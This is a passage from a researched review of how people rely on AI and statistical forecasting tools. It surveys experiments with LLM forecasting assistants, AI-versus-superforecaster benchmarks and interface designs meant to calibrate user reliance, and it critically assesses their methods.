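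Benjamin and colleagues found no clear link between the features of a question and whether people or models would do better on it. Late in the competition, they trained another program to identify model forecasts that would score worse than giving every answer an equal chance. Given one forecast that did and one that didn't, the program would rank them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the visual-search experiment, people could learn that old data made the aid fail. There are fewer such cues for world events, and in the first months of the competition too few questions had been resolved to show even which model was best.

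### Language models as forecasting assistants

A statistical model gives a forecast and perhaps a chart, while a language model can also discuss the question. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether such discussion helps people forecast in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about quantities during or at the end of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe.

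All participants could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a *superforecaster*, a term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Another group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that was instructed not to make forecasts. The experiment therefore can't show how people would have done without a chatbot.

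Schoenegger and colleagues also asked the good and poor assistants for direct forecasts. In the table, "off by" is how far these forecasts were from the true figure. Users' errors are adjusted for how much the control group's answers varied on each question, so that they are on a common scale.

| Question | Good assistant off by | Poor assistant off by | Control users' error | Good-assistant users' error | Poor-assistant users' error |
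|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals in Europe | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Overall, errors were 24% smaller than the control group's for people with the good assistant and 28% smaller for people with the poor one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. Much of the poor assistant's success came from the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many participants may have confused it with Bitcoin's price, which is a much smaller number. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor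 one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison needs repeating.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that even a deliberately bad assistant helped because discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that many people had no idea how many flights there are in a day, so even a figure 46% too high was better than their guess. Users also didn't simply copy the direct forecasts in the table. On flights, those with the poor assistant did better than those with the good one. The model's answers varied from one conversation to the next, so users may not have received the same figures.

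The poor assistant did make forecasts less accurate when Schoenegger and colleagues took the median answer of each group. Without the hash-rate question, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the poor assistant. The control group's individual errors were larger, but they partly cancelled out because some people guessed too high and others too low. The poor assistant's direct forecasts were all too high. If it pushed most of its users in the same direction, taking the median couldn't correct the error. A company whose planners all consult the same chatbot could have this problem even if the chatbot improves each planner's forecasts.

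Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the assistants helped on hard and easy questions. Participants had rated the questions about sea arrivals and the hash rate as the hardest. When the hash rate question is excluded, the poor assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, but sea arrivals is then the only hard question, and one question can't show how difficulty affects reliance in general.

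Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the assistants helped skilled and less skilled forecasters equally, whereas Benjamin and colleagues thought that mainly skilled users gained from model forecasts. Neither result is strong. Schoenegger and colleagues judged skill from forecasts about only three events. They also didn't ask people for forecasts before they used the assistant, so nobody can calculate how often people gave up a good answer for a bad one.

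### AI forecasters and skilled humans in late 2026

AI systems have since become much better forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases of figures such as share prices. As Epoch AI points out, nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer, so the answers can't be in their training data. Tests on past events, by contrast, can leak information about what happened, so *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept them as conclusive evidence that a system matches top human forecasters.

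The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model at the time, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. ForecastBench scores only the probability given to the event happening, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, though the paper described ForecastBench as relatively easy.

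In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the human forecasts dated from 2024. Because the people and systems had answered different questions, the institute compared them using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

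The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with its team of professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

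Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. An AI system won the summer contest in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. However, he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

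The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. So someone who is not a superforecaster should expect that overriding such a system's forecasts will make them less accurate on average, unless she has relevant information that the system lacks.

### From a leaderboard to a single question

A leaderboard score is capability information, and it has the same weakness as any other average. Suppose a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event has a Brier score 0.02 better than some tool's. If the tool gives a probability f when the true one is p, its expected score is:

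p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the tool's disadvantage. It averages 0.02 if the tool is off by about 14 percentage points on every question. It also averages 0.02 if the tool is perfect on 49 questions out of 50 and, on the other, assigns zero probability to an event that is certain to happen. Users therefore can't tell from the average whether a tool is a little unreliable everywhere or makes a rare error that could ruin a company using it to predict a collapse in demand.

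The mix of questions also affects the score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that for half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price already implied a probability within five points of 0% or 100%. Managers usually need help with questions whose answers are less obvious.

ForecastBench also gives its forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had repeated that price, and none clearly did better after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a 100-point index where always answering 50% would score 50. These models lack the research tools of the leading systems, which would probably lose less without the price. But there is no betting market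 for next month's sales of a particular shoe, and a good score on questions with a price may be a poor guide to accuracy on questions without one.

Tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen, while companies tend to ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if they cut a price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems have probably improved since, but the institute was still preparing a better test.

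Some questions also resolve too far in the future for anyone to have a track record on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After about five minutes, it returned a probability of 7%. Its answer included reasons, such as the large number of viruses that cause colds and the cost of cleaning indoor air, and a warning that the country doesn't routinely count colds. A reader can check those reasons now, but if the rate hasn't halved by 2040, she won't know whether 7% was a better forecast than 1% or 20%, because that outcome was likely under all three.

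## Changes to the display that reduce over-reliance

Designers can influence how much users rely on a forecast by changing what the display shows and when, even when users won't learn the outcome for months or years. Many such changes make people follow a tool less, which helps only if most of the advice they reject is bad.

Suppose the experienced dispatcher always follows the tool, and a new warning makes her reject its forecast in a random fifth of the cases where she disagrees with it. Over 100 deliveries, she avoids 2.7 errors and makes 4.3 new ones on average. She over-relies less but is less accurate. If a mountain error counts ten times as much as a routine one, the warning lowers her loss slightly, from 149.6 to 144.2. A warning that made her reject the tool only in the mountains would lower it to 110.6.

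Simple changes often seem to have the same effect as the random warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with a language model's help. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that only implied the answer. Each change reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but people's reliance generally became no more appropriate. Some people became more confident after relying on the model badly.

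*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found a similar trade-off in three experiments with second opinions. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more. When they could choose whether and when to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes over-relied less without under-relying more.

### Showing a cue only when the user needs it

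*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a system that steps in only when someone seems to be making the wrong choice between using a tool and doing the task themselves. It needs estimates of the tool's chance of doing the task correctly (P_auto) and the person's chance (P_man). The system treats choosing the tool as a sign that the person expects it to do better than they would, rather than asking how much they trust it.

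- Over-trust: she chooses the tool although P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: she does the task herself although P_man < P_auto

In the tested version, a cue appears if the user over-trusts the tool on the current task and did so on at least one of the previous two tasks. The experienced dispatcher would therefore see a cue if she kept following the tool in the mountains, but the new dispatcher wouldn't, because the tool forecasts better than she does there.

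In the experiment, 116 people flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they could look for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, and the instructions gave human accuracy as about 75%.

| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
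|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without cues barely changed their behaviour, although the indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the message were significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38).

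People improved because they used the drone less. In the storm, they were right on about 86% of the roads they inspected themselves. At that rate, someone who inspects 22% of the roads should be right 58% of the time overall, and someone who inspects 63% should be right 73% of the time. Both figures are close to the actual results.

Using the drone less was the right response to the storm, so any warning that put people off it would have helped. The experiment therefore can't show whether the cues helped people tell when the drone was reliable. The storm also lasted until the end, so nobody had to decide when to start using the drone again. Another 78 people steered off course and ran out of time, which left groups of only 18 to 29. The potholes were also simulated, so missing one harmed nobody.

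How well the user would do alone (P_man) is hard to estimate in practice. Ma and colleagues' estimates of individual ability, for example, were only moderately accurate. With good estimates, a system could also hide the forecast when the user would do better without it, as one of their designs did.

### Predicting what a cue will do

A cue is wasted on someone who would make the right choice without it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a system called Pred-RC that predicts a cue's effect before showing it:

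1. It estimates p, the tool's chance of succeeding at the current task.
2. It predicts r, the chance that the user will choose the tool, once with the cue and once without. The prediction uses her earlier tasks and choices and the cues she saw.
3. It calculates the gap |r − p| for both cases.
4. It shows the cue if this would narrow the gap by more than a set amount. (The formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, which contradicts the paper's explanation and examples.)

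In one case, the tool had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted that the participant would choose the tool 65.7% of the time with the cue and 34.9% without it. Showing the cue would narrow the gap between the tool's chance of success and the predicted rate of choosing it from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the tool.

Fukuchi and Yamada trained the prediction model on the choices of 151 people, then tested Pred-RC with 52 others. Each participant saw 60 images of distorted letters and digits, and chose whether to type the characters or leave them to a tool that could read about half the images. The cue showed the tool's confidence. People chose less well when the researchers removed cues at random, but the number of cues made little difference to how well they chose when Pred-RC decided which ones to leave out.

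This suggests that users don't need a confidence score beside every forecast. Many participants had noticed features, such as a blue background, that they could use to predict when the tool would succeed, so they often didn't need the cue. But the experiment doesn't show that Pred-RC reduces over-reliance more than constant cues do. The people who saw random cues also came from the earlier round of data collection, so Fukuchi and Yamada didn't assign participants to the two methods at random.

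They scored choices with an F-score, which combines how often the tool was right when people chose it with how often people chose it when it was right. The score partly reflects how well people could tell when the tool was right, but someone who always chose a tool that is right half the time would still score 0.67 out of 1.

Pred-RC also has the wrong target, because it is designed to make reliance proportional to reliability, as Short recommended for snowfall forecasts. If a tool is right 70% of the time and the user 60%, she would normally do best to follow the tool every time, but Pred-RC could withhold a cue that would persuade her to do so. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the system does not account for the person's own ability. In their test, people were right on 84% of the images they typed themselves. Comparing p with people's own accuracy, as Okamura and Yamada's rule does,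 would give a better target. The stakes in the test were also low, as participants received 100 yen (less than a dollar).

### Adjusting explanations to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) varied what an AI assistant showed people based on how much they said they trusted it. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its next answer. If it was above 8, the assistant added a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

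Some participants answered science questions using a simulated assistant that was either calibrated or overconfident. Doctors used the calibrated version to diagnose invented patients.

Without explanations, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The table shows how much explanations changed results, compared with no explanations at the same levels of trust. The ranges cover both tasks and both assistants.

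| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance 13–31% lower | Over-reliance 10–23% lower |
| Under-reliance and over-reliance together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Final accuracy | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident assistant, even though that assistant was right slightly less often (64%) than people working alone (67%). Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance with both assistants. In at least one setting they must have reduced under-reliance too, because the total of the two errors fell by more than over-reliance did. So people seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, which the drone experiment couldn't show.

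Giving everyone explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. With the overconfident assistant, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw no explanations.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried slowing people down. A ten-second pause before the final answer reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was thinking didn't help when trust was low.

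The explanations also worked when 60 people used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer the science questions. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42% with counter-explanations and 56% without them. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44% with supporting explanations and 65% without them.

These results call for caution because each group had only 20 or 30 people, and some participants rarely reported very high or low trust. Earlier explanations may have influenced who reached those levels, so the people compared may have differed in other ways. High trust can also be justified. If a demand model is much better than the manager, a counter-explanation could lead her to reject a good forecast.

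The method also needs users to rate their trust continually. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions instead, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, which users of most forecasts can't do. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, and the doctors' decisions didn't affect real patients.

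### Asking questions about the case

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six displays in a study of 108 people. Participants chose the better meal for someone with type 2 diabetes from each of 20 pairs. They chose first on their own, again after seeing the AI's pick, and a third time with one of the six displays. The researchers measured reliance by comparing how often people followed right advice with how often they followed wrong advice, so the measure reflects how well people told the two apart.

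| Display before the third choice | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|
| Confidence estimates for the AI and the participant | Significant improvement |
| Questions about the meals | Significant improvement |
| Written explanation | Slight improvement, not significant |
| Labelled pictures of the food | Slight improvement, not significant |
| Participants rate their own and the AI's confidence | Little change |
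| Chart of past results for the AI and the participant | Slight decline, not significant |

Asking participants how the food in each meal would affect blood sugar could help them spot the AI's mistakes. One participant noticed that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A forecasting tool could ask a shopkeeper about local events that the model might have missed.

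The evidence that questions work better than the other displays is weak. For reliance, Chen, Luo and Sra compared each group of 18 people only with itself, so their results don't show whether one display improved reliance more than another. The questions didn't significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), yet the researchers later write that the questions made reliance worse and decisions more accurate. They also write that the questions significantly reduced trust, but their table lists that result under the chart of past results, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

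The study's 2,160 decisions suggest that people needed help accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. Participants were right 65% of the time alone and 68% after seeing the AI's pick, but the AI was right 78% of the time. They accepted its advice 46% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong, and only 42% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right. A display that only made them more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy. The decisions were high-stakes only in the scenario, since participants could earn a $1 bonus for more than 75% accuracy.

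### Asking for the user's own forecast first

Someone who makes a forecast before seeing the tool's answer has something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two other *cognitive forcing functions*, features meant to interrupt quick acceptance. One of the others made people wait for advice, and the other made them ask for it. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, these features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, they require extra effort from users, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rate such designs less favourably.

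The most encouraging result comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, in which trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who chose first were less likely to end up repeating a misleading recommendation. They did better mainly when the AI was wrong, which suggests they were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

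*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements that also seem to support having people judge before they see the AI's assessment, but the evidence is weaker. When the AI was wrong, people who judged first were more accurate than people who had already seen its assessment. But the comparison used the first group's judgements from before they saw the assessment, so it shows that bad advice can mislead people but doesn't show that judging first protects them once they see the advice.

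Committing to an answer first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical image reading, people who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, although it was more accurate than they were. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who answer first make less use of better advice. But Spillner and colleagues found more over-reliance among people who forecast first, so the effect may vary with the task.

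Asking the baker for her numerical forecast before showing her the model's also helps when the two are blended, because the best blend depends on her forecast containing information of its own. If she sees the model's forecast of 140 loaves before writing down 135, her figure may add very little. Recording her first forecasts also builds the record of her accuracy that a system like Okamura and Yamada's needs.

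### Practising on failures

A practice session can include cases the tool gets wrong, so that users learn what its failures look like. The closest evidence is a study by Chiang and a co-author, which *Knowing About Knowing* describes. In it, a brief lesson on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model for cases unlike those in its training data. This is more selective than a general warning, though a lesson isn't the same as practising on failures.

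A random set of practice cases may contain too few failures. If the dispatcher practises on 20 typical deliveries, about six will cross the mountains, and the tool has a one in eight chance of getting at least five of those right. If she practises on 20 mountain deliveries instead, it has only about a 1% chance of getting at least 80% right. But she should also practise on routine deliveries and see a separate score for each kind of road. Otherwise she may conclude that the tool is bad everywhere, as students in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues did after seeing an aid's errors.

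*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations secretly add mistakes to an AI's output during normal work and see whether users catch them. Users who don't might need training. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary healthcare case and doesn't report an experiment.

Someone who rejects every forecast would pass a drill that tests whether users spot planted errors, so an organisation should also check how often users accept good forecasts. Drills could show how people behave when real money or safety is at stake, but the organisation would have to catch every planted error before anyone acted on it.
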